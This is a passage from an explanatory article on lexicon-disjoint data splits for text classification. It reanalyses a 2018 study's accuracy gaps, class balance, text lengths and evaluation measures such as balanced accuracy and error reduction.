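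A keyword of one class can therefore still occur in documents of other classes, on either side of the split. Film reviews will have many such cases, since a phrase like "great movie" is common in both positive classes, and negative reviews often praise something. For example, suppose "very impressive" is a keyword of positive reviews only, and 800 positive and 100 negative reviews contain it. The split might send all 800 positive reviews to the test set. It ignores the phrase when it divides the negative reviews, so perhaps 60 of them go into the training set and 40 into the test set. All 60 training reviews with "very impressive" are then negative, and a classifier can learn that the phrase signals a bad review. In the test set, 800 of the 840 reviews that contain it are positive.

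In that case, the classifier has learned a misleading cue, which is worse than having no cue. The correct label for each complete review is unchanged, as the covariate shift assumption requires, but the label that this one phrase suggests has reversed. A researcher could prevent this by putting all the classes and their keywords into one graph. The guarantee would then cover the whole dataset, but the graph would have many more links and a greater risk that everything would merge.

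The guarantee also doesn't cover the individual words in a phrase. If "great movie" is a training keyword but "great" is not a keyword, a test review can still contain "a great cast". Making "great" a keyword would prevent this by putting every review that contains the word, including those with "great movie", in one component. Single-word keywords give stronger protection than phrases, but they usually occur in more documents, which makes components more likely to merge.

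"Great movie" and "great movies" count as different phrases unless the researcher first replaces words with their dictionary forms, and synonyms count as different phrases even then. The guarantee covers only the top k phrases. If k is 1,500, the phrase ranked 1,501 may be almost as strong a cue as the one ranked just above it, yet it can appear in both the training and test sets.

### The method in outline

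The pseudocode below retries each class separately. Sachan and colleagues don't give their cutoff, and their description is also consistent with using the same k for all classes.

```
for each class c:
    K = the k highest-scoring keywords of c
    loop:
        link each keyword in K to the documents of c that contain it
        find the connected components
        train[c] = documents in the largest component
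        test[c]  = all other documents of c
        if size(test[c]) / size(train[c]) >= cutoff: leave the loop
        remove the lowest-scoring keywords from K
    keywords[c] = K

for each class c:
    for each w in keywords[c]:
        if w occurs in both train[c] and test[c]: report an error
```

The loop always ends, because with no keywords left, every document would be its own component and the training set would contain only one document. Some value of k may make both sets large enough, but removing a single keyword can move thousands of documents out of the training set at once, so the ratio can jump past the target. Matching the two splits in size and class balance takes further work.

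The second part of the pseudocode checks the finished split. It should search the texts rather than the graph, because the graph may be missing links. *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026) warns of this problem in a collection of recordings that reuse parts of other recordings. Missing link data made components that belonged together appear separate, so related recordings could end up on both sides of the split. With text, the usual causes would be misspellings and inconsistent handling of punctuation. A search for exact phrases will miss a review that praises a "fantastc movie", so it helps to correct common misspellings first.

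It also helps to count how often each keyword occurs in the training texts of other classes, to find cases like "very impressive". Another check is to measure how similar the two sets still are overall. For a filter that detects unsafe prompts, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) compared every test prompt with every training prompt by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. It kept the highest value for each test prompt and did the same with 2-grams. In one pairing of datasets, the highest single-word similarity was below 0.1 for 43.33% of the test prompts, so these shared little vocabulary with even the closest training prompt.

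A low value was welcome there because the aim was to find out how new the test prompts were. In a lexicon-disjoint split, the values should be close to those for a random split of the same documents, apart from the effect of the keywords. If they are much lower, the components have probably separated whole subjects, such as horror films from comedies, and the classifier will face new subjects as well as new keywords in the test set.

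## How are class balance, size and text length kept comparable?

We can attribute the accuracy gap to keywords only if the two splits are otherwise similar. A difference in class balance is easy to overlook, but it can change accuracy even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of positive reviews but only 70% of negative ones (its recall for each class). If half the test reviews are positive, its accuracy is 80%. If 80% of them are positive, its accuracy is 86% (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70).

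A difference in class balance between the test sets can hide or exaggerate a real loss. Suppose unfamiliar keywords lower a classifier's recall by 6 points in each class, from 90% to 84% on positive reviews and from 70% to 64% on negative ones. If the random test set is half positive and the lexicon-disjoint test set is 80% positive, accuracy is 80% on both and the gap is zero. If the lexicon-disjoint test set is only 20% positive, its accuracy is 68% and the gap is 12 points, twice the real loss.

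Class shares in the training set matter too, because a classifier that has seen mostly positive reviews will tend to label doubtful ones positive. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, tested hate speech detectors on deliberately hard splits and required the same class shares in training and test sets. Otherwise, they point out, a change in performance could come from either harder texts or the different mix of labels. Wecker et al. (2020) similarly designed *ClusterDataSplit* to make test sets that differ from the training data in vocabulary but have a similar mix of labels.

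### What the 2018 method controls

Sachan and colleagues set a minimum test-to-training ratio for each class, which prevents any class from having almost no test texts. But the ratio can still be much higher in one class than in another, and their random split matches only the overall ratio.

Their smallest dataset, ACL IMDB, has equal numbers of positive and negative film reviews. The lexicon-disjoint split puts about 23,000 reviews in the training set and 26,000 in the test set. These invented counts would fit both totals:

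| Class | Training reviews | Test reviews | Test-to-training ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 14,000 | 11,000 | 0.79 |
| Negative | 9,000 | 15,000 | 1.67 |

Both classes would pass a cutoff of 0.6, but the training set would be 61% positive and the test set 42%. Sachan and colleagues write that they took care of class imbalance. However, they don't publish counts for each class, so readers can't check this from the paper.

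A researcher building a new split can avoid the problem by giving the random split the same class counts as the lexicon-disjoint one. For the table above, the random split would have 14,000 randomly chosen positive reviews and 9,000 randomly chosen negative reviews in training, and the rest in the test set. The share of positive reviews would still differ between training and test, but it would differ in the same way in both splits. In the earlier example, a random test set that was also 80% positive would give an accuracy of 86%, compared with 80% on the lexicon-disjoint test set, so the gap would be the correct 6 points.

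### How similar were the 2018 splits?

Sachan and colleagues do publish totals, vocabulary sizes and mean text lengths:

| Dataset and split | Classes | Texts, training / test | Different words, training / test | Mean length in words, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts, lexicon-disjoint | 127 | 668,000 / 438,000 | 297,000 / 238,000 | 162 / 140 |
| Scientific abstracts, random | 127 | 664,000 / 443,000 | 301,000 / 244,000 | 153 / 153 |
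| IMDB reviews, lexicon-disjoint | 5 | 1.48 million / 1.07 million | 590,000 / 509,000 | 299 / 252 |
| IMDB reviews, random | 5 | 1.49 million / 1.07 million | 601,000 / 505,000 | 278 / 281 |
| ACL IMDB, lexicon-disjoint | 2 | 23,000 / 26,000 | 75,000 / 78,000 | 290 / 254 |
| ACL IMDB, random | 2 | 25,000 / 25,000 | 75,000 / 74,000 | 234 / 228 |

They give the test-to-training ratio of the two larger datasets as 0.6, but the ratio calculated from these counts is about 0.66 for the abstracts and 0.72 for the reviews. The 0.6 may instead be the share of texts in the training set, which is 60% for the abstracts and 58% for the reviews. This discrepancy matters less for the comparison than the sizes of the two training sets, which differ by less than 1% within each larger dataset.

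On ACL IMDB, the lexicon-disjoint training set is about 8% smaller than the random one, which could widen the gap slightly. A difference in how films are divided could narrow it. According to the dataset's description on Hugging Face, the original training and test sets have no films in common, so a classifier gains little by memorising words specific to one film. Sachan and colleagues used this original division as their random split. For the lexicon-disjoint split, they pooled all the reviews and divided them again by keyword, so reviews of the same film could end up on both sides.

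Two training sets of equal size can also differ in variety. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *ReLaG*, divided collections of molecules and proteins by keeping groups of related items together. They found that the number of groups predicted generalisation better than the number of items did. In a lexicon-disjoint split, the training texts of each class all come from one connected component, whereas a random training set draws on every component. This seems to have made little difference to variety in 2018, since the lexicon-disjoint training abstracts contain only about 1% fewer different words than the random ones. That comparison is rough, because rare words make up much of any vocabulary count.

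### Why the test texts are shorter

In all three lexicon-disjoint splits, the test texts are shorter on average than the training texts, by 14% for the abstracts, 16% for the IMDB reviews and 12% for ACL IMDB. In the random splits, the difference is at most 3%.

The method tends to put shorter reviews in the test set and longer ones in the training set. Suppose each word has a 1 in 200 chance of beginning a keyword, independently of the others. A review of 100 words then has a 61% chance of containing no keyword (0.995¹⁰⁰), and a review of 300 words has a 22% chance. Reviews without keywords normally go into the test set. Longer reviews are also more likely to contain several keywords, and each keyword may link the review to the largest component, which goes into the training set.

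Text length could account for part of an accuracy gap because a short text gives a classifier less evidence, but it doesn't always matter. Larson and Shah describe a split of single sentences from film reviews in which training sentences averaged 7.2 words and test sentences 15.3. Accuracy was the same as on a random split because the classifier did about equally well on short and long sentences.

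To remove this length difference from the comparison, a researcher can sort the texts of each class into length bands, such as under 100 words and 100 to 200 words, and build the random split with the same number of texts in each band as the lexicon-disjoint split. Both splits would then have the same surplus of short test texts.

### Two mean lengths for the same reviews

The mean lengths for ACL IMDB can't all be right if both splits contain the same reviews and the researchers counted words the same way, because the average for the whole dataset should not depend on how it is divided. The lexicon-disjoint figures give an overall average of 271 words, but the random figures give 231. For the other two datasets, the overall averages match across splits, at about 153 words for the abstracts and about 279 for the IMDB reviews.

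The lexicon-disjoint split has about 1,000 fewer reviews in the table, perhaps because of rounding, but this can't explain why its reviews are longer on average. Its 49,000 reviews would contain 13.3 million words, more than the 11.6 million in all 50,000 reviews of the random split.

Most likely, one count includes punctuation marks and the other doesn't. In a later paper, *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019) treated every punctuation mark as a separate word and reported a mean of 268 for the same dataset. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) removed punctuation, along with words that occur only once, and its figures average about 239. A catalogue entry for the dataset from TIB, a German science library, gives 231. Punctuation makes a text much longer but adds hardly anything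 to the vocabulary, which would explain why the vocabulary sizes of the two splits agree.

If so, only the random-split figures of 234 and 228 leave out punctuation, and counting it would raise both to roughly 270. The gap between 290 and 234 would then not show that the lexicon-disjoint split has much longer training reviews. The comparison between 290 and 254 is still sound, assuming that Sachan and colleagues counted both sides of that split in the same way.

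### Choosing components to meet a target for every class

A stricter method sets a target for each class and then looks for components that meet it. Each component is an indivisible block with a known number of texts from each class. Let n(i, c) be the number of texts of class c in component i, let t(c) be the number of test texts wanted from that class, and let x(i) be 1 if component i goes into the test set and 0 if it goes into the training set. The researcher needs values of x for which

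x(1) · n(1, c) + x(2) · n(2, c) + … = t(c) for every class c

This is the multidimensional subset-sum problem. The ordinary subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. In the multidimensional version, each item has several numbers, here one for each class, and the chosen items must match a total for each class. If each class has its own graph, as in the 2018 method, researchers can solve an ordinary subset-sum problem for each class. They need the multidimensional version when all classes share one graph, because a component can then contain texts from several classes.

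Here is a small invented dataset of 40 reviews in four components:

| Component | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

A test set with 40% of each class would contain 8 positive and 8 negative reviews. B and C together contain exactly that many, which leaves 12 of each class for training. The 2018 rule would have put only A in the training set, leaving 8 positive and 11 negative reviews for testing.

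Suppose a new keyword links C and D into one component with 3 positive and 9 negative reviews. No choice of components now gives 8 positive and 8 negative reviews. The closest is B with the merged component, which again gives 8 and 11. The test set is then 42% positive and the training set 57%.

Züfle and colleagues met the same difficulty with clusters, groups of texts that a language model represents in similar ways. They tried dividing the data into 3 to 50 clusters and chose the solution closest to the target, using as few clusters as possible. If it still missed the target, they filled the test set with individual texts from another randomly chosen cluster. This would be risky in a lexicon-disjoint split, because a review taken out of its component shares a keyword with at least one review left behind.

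Deleting reviews is safer, since it can't create an overlap. In the example, removing three negative reviews from the test set and three positive ones from the training set would balance both. The random split should also leave out these 6 of the 40 reviews. Reviews without keywords can also make up a shortage in either set, instead of nearly all going into the test set.

Another option is to accept a small error in the class counts. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2025) describes a program for dividing biological data that requires each set to contain at least a fraction 1 − δ of the intended number from every class. With δ at 0.25, the example would need at least 9 training and 6 test reviews from each class. The closest split has 9 negative training reviews, so it just passes, but it would fail with δ at 0.1.

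Among the splits that pass, DataSAIL looks for one with as little similarity as possible between the sets. Joeres and colleagues proved this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. DataSAIL therefore first groups the data into a fixed number of clusters, then passes these to a standard optimisation program. Grouping whole components this way would be safe for a lexicon-disjoint split, because it never separates two linked texts.

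With 20 components, there are about a million ways to divide them between train and test, and a computer can try them all. With 100 there are about 10³⁰, which is too many to try. Matching the class balance exactly for all 127 subjects in the scientific abstracts would be hard, so some tolerance is sensible. If one component contains 90% of a class, no way of dividing the components will balance that class.

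### Measures for unequal classes

If the classes remain unequal, the researcher can use a measure that depends less on their shares. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls, with every class counted equally:

balanced accuracy = (recall for class 1 + … + recall for class n) / n

Macro-averaged F1, or macro F1, is the average of the F1 scores for each class. It still depends on how common the classes are, because F1 combines recall with precision. If negative reviews become more common, the classifier will wrongly label more of them positive, and precision for the positive class will fall even if recall for both classes stays the same.

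For the classifier at the start of this section, with recalls of 90% and 70%, the three measures give these percentages:

| Test set | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% positive | 80 | 80 | 79.8 |
| 80% positive | 86 | 80 | 78.9 |
| 20% positive | 74 | 80 | 69.6 |

Only balanced accuracy is the same in all three rows. If each recall fell by 6 points, balanced accuracy would also fall by 6 points, to 74%, whatever the class shares. Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that balanced accuracy is independent of class shares for any number of classes, and that macro F1 lacks this property. He also warns that some papers call a different formula "macro F1", the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two versions can differ by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a paper should state which one it uses.

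The choice of measure can change which classifier looks better. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compared two classifiers that look for rule violations in chatbot responses, on a test set in which 8.3% of the responses were violations. The first found 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the other responses. The second found 57% and passed 92%. The second classifier scored higher on accuracy and macro F1, but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75.

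Balanced accuracy corrects only for the number of test texts in each class. If the negative test reviews are shorter than the negative training reviews, or are about different kinds of films, recall on negative reviews can change, which also changes balanced accuracy. Opitz notes that his analysis does not account for such shifts.

Balanced accuracy also cannot undo the effects of an unbalanced training set. A classifier trained on too many positive reviews may gain recall on positive reviews and lose it on negative ones, and the two changes need not cancel out. Changing the decision threshold may recover some of the loss, for example by requiring an estimated probability of 60% instead of 50% before labelling a review positive. But balanced accuracy describes a classifier at only one threshold, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, so it would not show whether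 a different threshold would work better.

When there are many classes, the small ones can make the average recall noisy. Some subjects in the scientific abstracts have as few as 500 papers, which would leave about 200 for testing. At a recall of 50%, the standard error for such a subject would be about 3.5 points, yet it would count as much in the average as a subject with thousands of test papers. Opitz recommends considering accuracy and balanced accuracy together, along with the recall for each class if there are only a few classes. Sachan and colleagues report only accuracy.

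## How far does accuracy fall when the keywords are new?

Sachan and colleagues ran nine standard classifiers on both splits of all three datasets, and accuracy was lower on the lexicon-disjoint split in all 27 comparisons. Accuracy fell by 17.2 to 24.6 points on the scientific abstracts, which have 127 subjects, and by 5.2 to 18.1 points on the IMDB reviews, which have five rating classes. It fell by 5.8 to 10.5 points on ACL IMDB, which has only positive and negative classes.

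### The nine classifiers

The classifiers were typical of the methods in use in 2018, from word counting to neural networks:

| Classifier | How it works |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Multiplies the probabilities of a text's n-grams under each class |
| Logistic regression | Learns a weight for each n-gram in each class and adds the weights up |
| DocVec | Learns one vector for each document by predicting the words in it |
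| FastText | Averages the vectors of words and parts of words |
| Deep Sets | Passes each word vector through a small network and keeps the highest value of each output |
| LSTM | Reads a text word by word and classifies it from the network's final state |
| BiLSTM | Reads a text in both directions and keeps the highest value of each unit along the way |
| CNN-MaxPool | Applies filters to short runs of words and keeps each filter's strongest response |
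| CNN-DynMaxPool | Does the same, but keeps the strongest response from each of several stretches of the text |

Naive Bayes and logistic regression are bag-of-words models, and they used tf-idf weights like those used to select the keywords. DocVec, FastText and Deep Sets represent words as vectors but make little or no use of word order. The LSTMs (recurrent networks) and CNNs (convolutional networks) use word order, but Sachan and colleagues doubted that such networks handle compositionality well.

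The networks used 300-dimensional word vectors and a vocabulary of the 80,000 most common words. All other words counted as unknown. These made up most of the distinct words in the IMDB reviews, although each one is rare.

### Accuracy on both splits

Each cell gives the accuracy on the random split, then the accuracy on the lexicon-disjoint split, with the gap in brackets:

| Classifier | ACL IMDB | IMDB reviews | Scientific abstracts |
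|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.8 → 79.3 (10.5) | 54.9 → 41.6 (13.3) | 57.6 → 40.4 (17.2) |
| Logistic regression | 90.5 → 80.6 (9.9) | 60.0 → 41.9 (18.1) | 65.2 → 40.6 (24.6) |
| DocVec | 88.6 → 82.8 (5.8) | 55.9 → 44.4 (11.5) | 62.6 → 38.9 (23.7) |
| FastText | 88.5 → 80.5 (8.0) | 57.9 → 45.1 (12.8) | 66.8 → 43.8 (23.0) |
| Deep Sets | 88.2 → 79.6 (8.6) | 52.0 → 46.8 (5.2) | 55.7 → 37.9 (17.8) |
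| LSTM | 90.6 → 81.9 (8.7) | 64.6 → 48.6 (16.0) | 65.0 → 45.3 (19.7) |
| BiLSTM | 91.4 → 83.1 (8.3) | 64.8 → 48.9 (15.9) | 67.8 → 46.5 (21.3) |
| CNN-MaxPool | 89.6 → 80.5 (9.1) | 50.5 → 44.1 (6.4) | 65.8 → 46.0 (19.8) |
| CNN-DynMaxPool | 90.0 → 80.9 (9.1) | 52.1 → 41.5 (10.6) | 66.6 → 45.5 (21.1) |

One gap in this table differs from the published one. For the BiLSTM on IMDB reviews, Sachan and colleagues print a gap of 18.9 points, both in their table and in their text. But 64.8 minus 48.9 is 15.9. A shorter version of the paper by Sachan and colleagues gives the two accuracies as 64.80 and 48.92, so the error is in the subtraction or the typing and not in the accuracies. The correction also fits their remark that logistic regression has the largest gap. On IMDB reviews its gap is 18.1 points, which is the largest only if the BiLSTM's is 15.9. (On ACL IMDB the remark is wrong either way,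 because naive Bayes has a slightly larger gap.)

The BiLSTM's 21.3-point drop from its random-split accuracy amounts to about 93,000 more misclassified abstracts in a test set of about 438,000. It still assigned 46.5% of the abstracts to the right one of 127 subjects, while guessing with equal probability would get less than 1% right. So the classifiers had learned a good deal that still worked when the selected keywords were new.

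On IMDB reviews, the two LSTMs did much better than the simpler models on both splits. The other results are more mixed than Sachan and colleagues suggest when they write that the convolutional and recurrent networks did much better on both splits. On the random split of the abstracts, FastText beat every network except the BiLSTM. On the lexicon-disjoint split of ACL IMDB, DocVec came within 0.3 points of the BiLSTM and beat the other three networks. The CNNs scored about 8 to 10 points below logistic regression on IMDB reviews even when the keywords were familiar.

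### Why a small gap is not a good score

On IMDB reviews, the BiLSTM is more accurate than Deep Sets on both splits, even though its accuracy falls further when the keywords are new. The BiLSTM falls by 15.9 points, to 48.9% on the lexicon-disjoint split, while Deep Sets falls by 5.2 points, to 46.8%. The BiLSTM has the larger fall only because it does so much better when the keywords are familiar. It leads by 12.8 points on the random split and by 2.1 points on the lexicon-disjoint split.

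A classifier that guessed at random would have an accuracy gap of about zero between any two splits with the same class balance. More generally, a classifier that has learned little from the keywords will lose little accuracy when they change.

A smaller gap between the two splits doesn't always mean a better model, as the two versions of the 2018 paper show. In the shorter version, Deep Sets scored 42.7% on the random split of the abstracts and 34.0% on the lexicon-disjoint split, a gap of 8.7 points. In the published version it scored 55.7% and 37.9%, a gap of 17.8 points. The later model is better on both splits, even though its gap is about twice as large. The paper doesn't explain what changed.

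Someone choosing a classifier for texts full of new terms should therefore look at its accuracy on the lexicon-disjoint split. The gap between its accuracies on the random and lexicon-disjoint splits estimates how much the random split overstates its accuracy on such texts. A paper needs to report only the two accuracies, since readers can calculate the gap from them, but the gap alone doesn't show how good the classifier is.

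### When the ranking of classifiers changes

The choice of split can also change which classifier looks better. Logistic regression beats Deep Sets by 8 points on the random split of the IMDB reviews (60.0% to 52.0%) but loses by almost 5 on the lexicon-disjoint split (41.9% to 46.8%).

Better use of word order can't explain this reversal, because Deep Sets ignores word order, while the n-grams in logistic regression capture a little of it. Sachan and colleagues suggest that models built on word vectors benefit because related words have similar vectors. DocVec and FastText also overtake logistic regression on this dataset, which fits that suggestion. On the abstracts, however, DocVec and Deep Sets stay behind logistic regression on both splits, so word vectors don't guarantee an advantage.

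Logistic regression and the LSTM are almost tied on the random split of the abstracts, at 65.2% and 65.0%, but the LSTM leads by 4.7 points when the keywords are new. A researcher who saw only the random-split result might reasonably choose logistic regression because it is simpler. Differences can also shrink with new keywords. Logistic regression's lead over naive Bayes on the abstracts falls from 7.6 points on the random split to 0.2 points with new keywords.

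Of the 36 pairs that the nine classifiers form, 6 change order between the random and the lexicon-disjoint split on the abstracts, 10 on IMDB reviews and 9 on ACL IMDB. Some of these changes involve differences of a few tenths of a point and may be due to chance. The BiLSTM comes first on both splits of every dataset, so the random split was enough to identify the best of the nine.

Søgaard and colleagues found a similar reversal in a different task, labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They scored programs on a scale where 0 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. On random splits, their program scored 0.962 with a final layer that chooses the labels of a sentence jointly, and 0.952 without it. On news text from another source, the program scored 0.927 with the layer and 0.930 without it.

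### Putting the datasets on one scale

A 10-point gap means more on some datasets than on others. With two equally common classes, guessing gets 50% right, so even a perfect classifier can lose only 50 points before it does no better than guessing, whereas with 127 classes it could lose almost 100.

The scale that Søgaard and colleagues used allows for this. They calculated the error reduction

r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

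where p_s is the accuracy of the classifier and p_b is the accuracy of a baseline. In most of their tasks, the baseline guesses labels at random in the proportions in which they occur. Its expected accuracy is the sum of the squared class shares, which is 0.5 for two equal classes and 0.68 if one class makes up 80% of the texts (0.8² + 0.2²). They chose this measure because they were comparing results from different samples of text.

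For the BiLSTM on ACL IMDB, with a baseline of 50%, the calculation is

random split: r = (0.914 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.83

lexicon-disjoint split: r = (0.831 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.66

The BiLSTM's error rate nearly doubles, from 8.6% with familiar keywords to 16.9% with new ones. Compared with guessing, it avoids 83% of errors when the keywords are familiar and 66% when they are new. The gap of 8.3 points is smaller than the 21.3 points on the abstracts, but someone relying on the classifier would still notice it.

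If the baseline is the same on both splits, the fall in r is simply the accuracy gap, written as a fraction, divided by 1 − p_b. Here are the results for the BiLSTM on all three datasets, assuming classes of equal size:

| | Scientific abstracts | IMDB reviews | ACL IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 0.8% | 20% | 50% |
| Accuracy gap, in points | 21.3 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Error rate, random → lexicon-disjoint | 32.2% → 53.5% | 35.2% → 51.1% | 8.6% → 16.9% |
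| Error reduction, random → lexicon-disjoint | 0.68 → 0.46 | 0.56 → 0.36 | 0.83 → 0.66 |
| Fall in error reduction | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The gap in points is more than two and a half times as large on the abstracts as on ACL IMDB, but the fall in error reduction is only about a quarter larger. The order reverses if we compare error rates by their ratio, since errors nearly double on ACL IMDB and rise by about two thirds on the abstracts. None of these measures is the only correct one, so anyone who says that one dataset "suffers more" than another needs to specify which measure they are using.

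The assumption of equal classes matters most for the IMDB reviews, because ratings on film websites are rarely spread evenly. If the true baseline were 30%, the fall in error reduction would be 0.23 instead of 0.20. For the abstracts, even a baseline of 5% would change the figure only from 0.21 to 0.22. When the class shares differ between the two splits, each split needs its own baseline.

### Do topic labels suffer more than sentiment labels?

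Averaged over the nine classifiers, the gap is 20.9 points on the abstracts, 12.2 on the IMDB reviews and 8.7 on ACL IMDB. The abstracts have topic labels and the reviews have sentiment labels, so topic classifiers may depend more on keywords, but the experiments don't test this directly.

There are reasons to expect such a difference. Pang and colleagues wrote in 2002 that topics are "often identifiable by keywords alone", while reviewers can express sentiment more subtly. The shuffling experiment in *Baseline Needs More Love* offers some support. Training the LSTM on shuffled text lowered its accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.1% to 93.5%, but made almost no difference when it sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics (72.8% with the original text, 72.9% with shuffled text). Word order evidently did not help it identify those topics, so a topic classifier that loses its best words has little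 else to use.

Technical terms may also be harder to replace. Word vectors can link "outstanding" to "fantastic", but "optical flow" has no everyday synonym. Other words in the abstract, such as "image" or "camera", may still suggest computer vision, but they could equally come from a robotics paper. Each paper in the dataset has a single primary subject, even if it could reasonably belong to two, and the technical terms may be needed to choose between them.

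However, the datasets differ in much more than the kind of label. The abstracts have 127 classes, many of them closely related, so a classifier that has lost its best evidence has many more wrong classes to choose from. The abstracts are also only a little over half as long as the IMDB reviews on average, which leaves less text to make up for a missing keyword. ACL IMDB is also easier because it labels reviews with a score of 4 or less out of 10 as negative and those with 7 or more as positive, and leaves out everything in between (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*). A classifier doesn't have to recognise a lukewarm review or tell "good" from "very good", as it does with the five rating classes.

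Correcting for chance removes much of the difference. The average fall in error reduction is 0.21 on the abstracts, 0.15 on the IMDB reviews and 0.17 on ACL IMDB, again assuming equal classes. The fall is still largest for topic labels, but not by much, and the two sentiment datasets swap order. The correction accounts only for guessing, not for closely related classes.

A fairer comparison would use the same number of classes and texts of similar length. A researcher could take abstracts from two subjects, build a lexicon-disjoint split, and compare the result with two-class reviews cut to the same length. Ideally, the researcher would try both a distant pair, such as robotics and number theory, and a close pair, such as robotics and computer vision. If the gap were much larger for the close pair, the similarity of the classes would explain more than the difference between topic and sentiment.

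### How far to trust these numbers

Sachan and colleagues had limited computing power and did little tuning of each classifier, which probably explains why their CNNs did poorly on IMDB reviews. CNN-MaxPool scored 14 points below the LSTM on the random split. On a similar task, predicting Yelp ratings from one to five stars, *Baseline Needs More Love* lists two CNNs at 58.6% and 59.5% and an LSTM at 58.2%. Better-trained CNNs would probably have scored higher on both IMDB splits, and the gaps between their two scores might well have grown, as the Deep Sets gap did on the abstracts. The CNNs' small published gaps are therefore weak evidence that they depend less on keywords.

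The paper also gives no error bars. The test sets are large enough to keep sampling error small. Even on ACL IMDB, with about 25,000 test reviews in each split, the standard error of the BiLSTM's gap is only about 0.3 points, if we treat the reviews as independent. But a neural network's results also vary slightly with its random starting values. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, trained three newer networks on ACL IMDB three times each, and the standard deviation of their accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.21 points. The 2018 networks may have varied more. A difference such as 48.9% against 48.6% between the two LSTMs on IMDB reviews therefore means little, but run-to-run variation of this size could not produce a gap of even 5 points.

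It is harder to judge how much the results depend on the particular split, because Sachan and colleagues built only one lexicon-disjoint split for each dataset. A different number of keywords, or a different method of choosing them, would have put other texts in the test set and might have changed the gap.

Finally, all nine classifiers predate the models that became standard soon afterwards. The paper appeared in August 2018, and BERT followed later that year. On the standard division of ACL IMDB, where the BiLSTM had scored 91.4%, Valdes Gonzalez got 93.4% from BERT and 94.8% from its relative RoBERTa after fine-tuning them, which means continuing their training on labelled examples. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received instructions but no labelled reviews, reached 96.1% and 96.5%. The best result cuts the BiLSTM's error rate from 8.6% to 3.5%. But the training and test reviews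 in this division cover different films while sharing keywords, so the improvement could come from better use of familiar keywords, of everything else, or of both.

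## What does the accuracy gap measure?

Sachan and colleagues take the gap as evidence that classifiers rely on keywords. On the lexicon-disjoint split of ACL IMDB, their networks learned the training reviews in one or two passes through the data, and the difference between training and test accuracy widened. They suggest that the networks memorise common keywords during training and then do badly on test reviews that don't contain them. They explain the low scores of the bag-of-words models in much the same way. The argument has three steps:

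1. The random and lexicon-disjoint splits differ only in whether the test keywords also occur in training.
2. Accuracy is lower on the lexicon-disjoint split, so the missing keywords must be the cause.
3. A classifier that needs familiar keywords is not composing the meaning of sentences.

Accuracy clearly falls, but the splits differ in more than their keywords, so part of the gap may have other causes. Even if missing keywords caused all of it, the gap would be weak evidence about composition.

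### Texts without keywords

If Sachan and colleagues followed their published steps exactly, all the documents without keywords went into the test set. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't report how many test documents contain a keyword. If it is right, some test documents are hard because they contain few strong cues, whether or not those cues appeared in training.

An accuracy gap can appear even when new keywords do no harm, because the two test sets can contain different shares of keyword-free reviews. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on reviews with a keyword, whether or not that keyword appeared in training, and 80% accurate on reviews without one. If 20% of the random test reviews are keyword-free, its accuracy on that test set is 92%. If 50% of the lexicon-disjoint test reviews are keyword-free, its accuracy there is 87.5%, which leaves a gap of 4.5 points.

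The same steps have the opposite effect on the training set. Documents can only be connected through keywords, so every training document must contain at least one. A classifier could probably label most of these texts from keywords alone, and would gain little from learning weaker cues such as "three times" and "again". That would fit how quickly the networks learned their training reviews. It would also mean that the split creates some of the reliance on keywords it is supposed to detect, because a random training set includes texts without keywords, from which a classifier can learn the weaker cues.

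Some of the keyword-free texts may be easy to classify. When the test set is too small, Sachan and colleagues shorten the keyword list, and a review then counts as keyword-free if they dropped its only keyword. The dropped keyword is still in the review and may also occur in the training set, so the classifier may have learned it.

The published steps may also be incomplete. "Computer vision" is a training keyword and "optical flow" is a test keyword of the same class. A single abstract in that class containing both phrases would have put them in the same component, and such abstracts are surely common. Sachan and colleagues may have dropped some documents that linked keywords or followed a further rule. Either could also have changed the number of keyword-free texts in the test set.

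### Shorter texts and different subjects

The test texts in the 2018 splits are also 12% to 16% shorter than the training texts, and short texts are often harder to classify. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that the AI-written texts a detector missed averaged 177 words, compared with 243 for those it caught. The human texts it wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it correctly passed.

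*Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting* (2022) describes how differences in text length can distort a comparison. Its classifier checked whether donors had correctly labelled aid projects as climate adaptation, and it agreed with the donors more often when the descriptions were longer. If descriptions grew longer over the years, better classification could look like more honest reporting. In a lexicon-disjoint test, poor classification of short texts could similarly look like reliance on keywords. But the length differences in the 2018 splits are fairly small, so they probably explain only a little of a 20-point gap.

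Differences in subject may matter more. Among the artificial intelligence abstracts, the training keywords include "reinforcement learning" and "markov decision processes", and the test keywords include "bayesian networks" and "graphical models". Papers on reinforcement learning discuss agents, rewards and policies, while papers on Bayesian networks discuss nodes and conditional independence. A classifier trained on the first set is therefore tested on a new subject as well as new keywords. It may also have learned to associate "bayesian networks" with another class, such as statistical machine learning, because that class's training papers can still contain the phrase.

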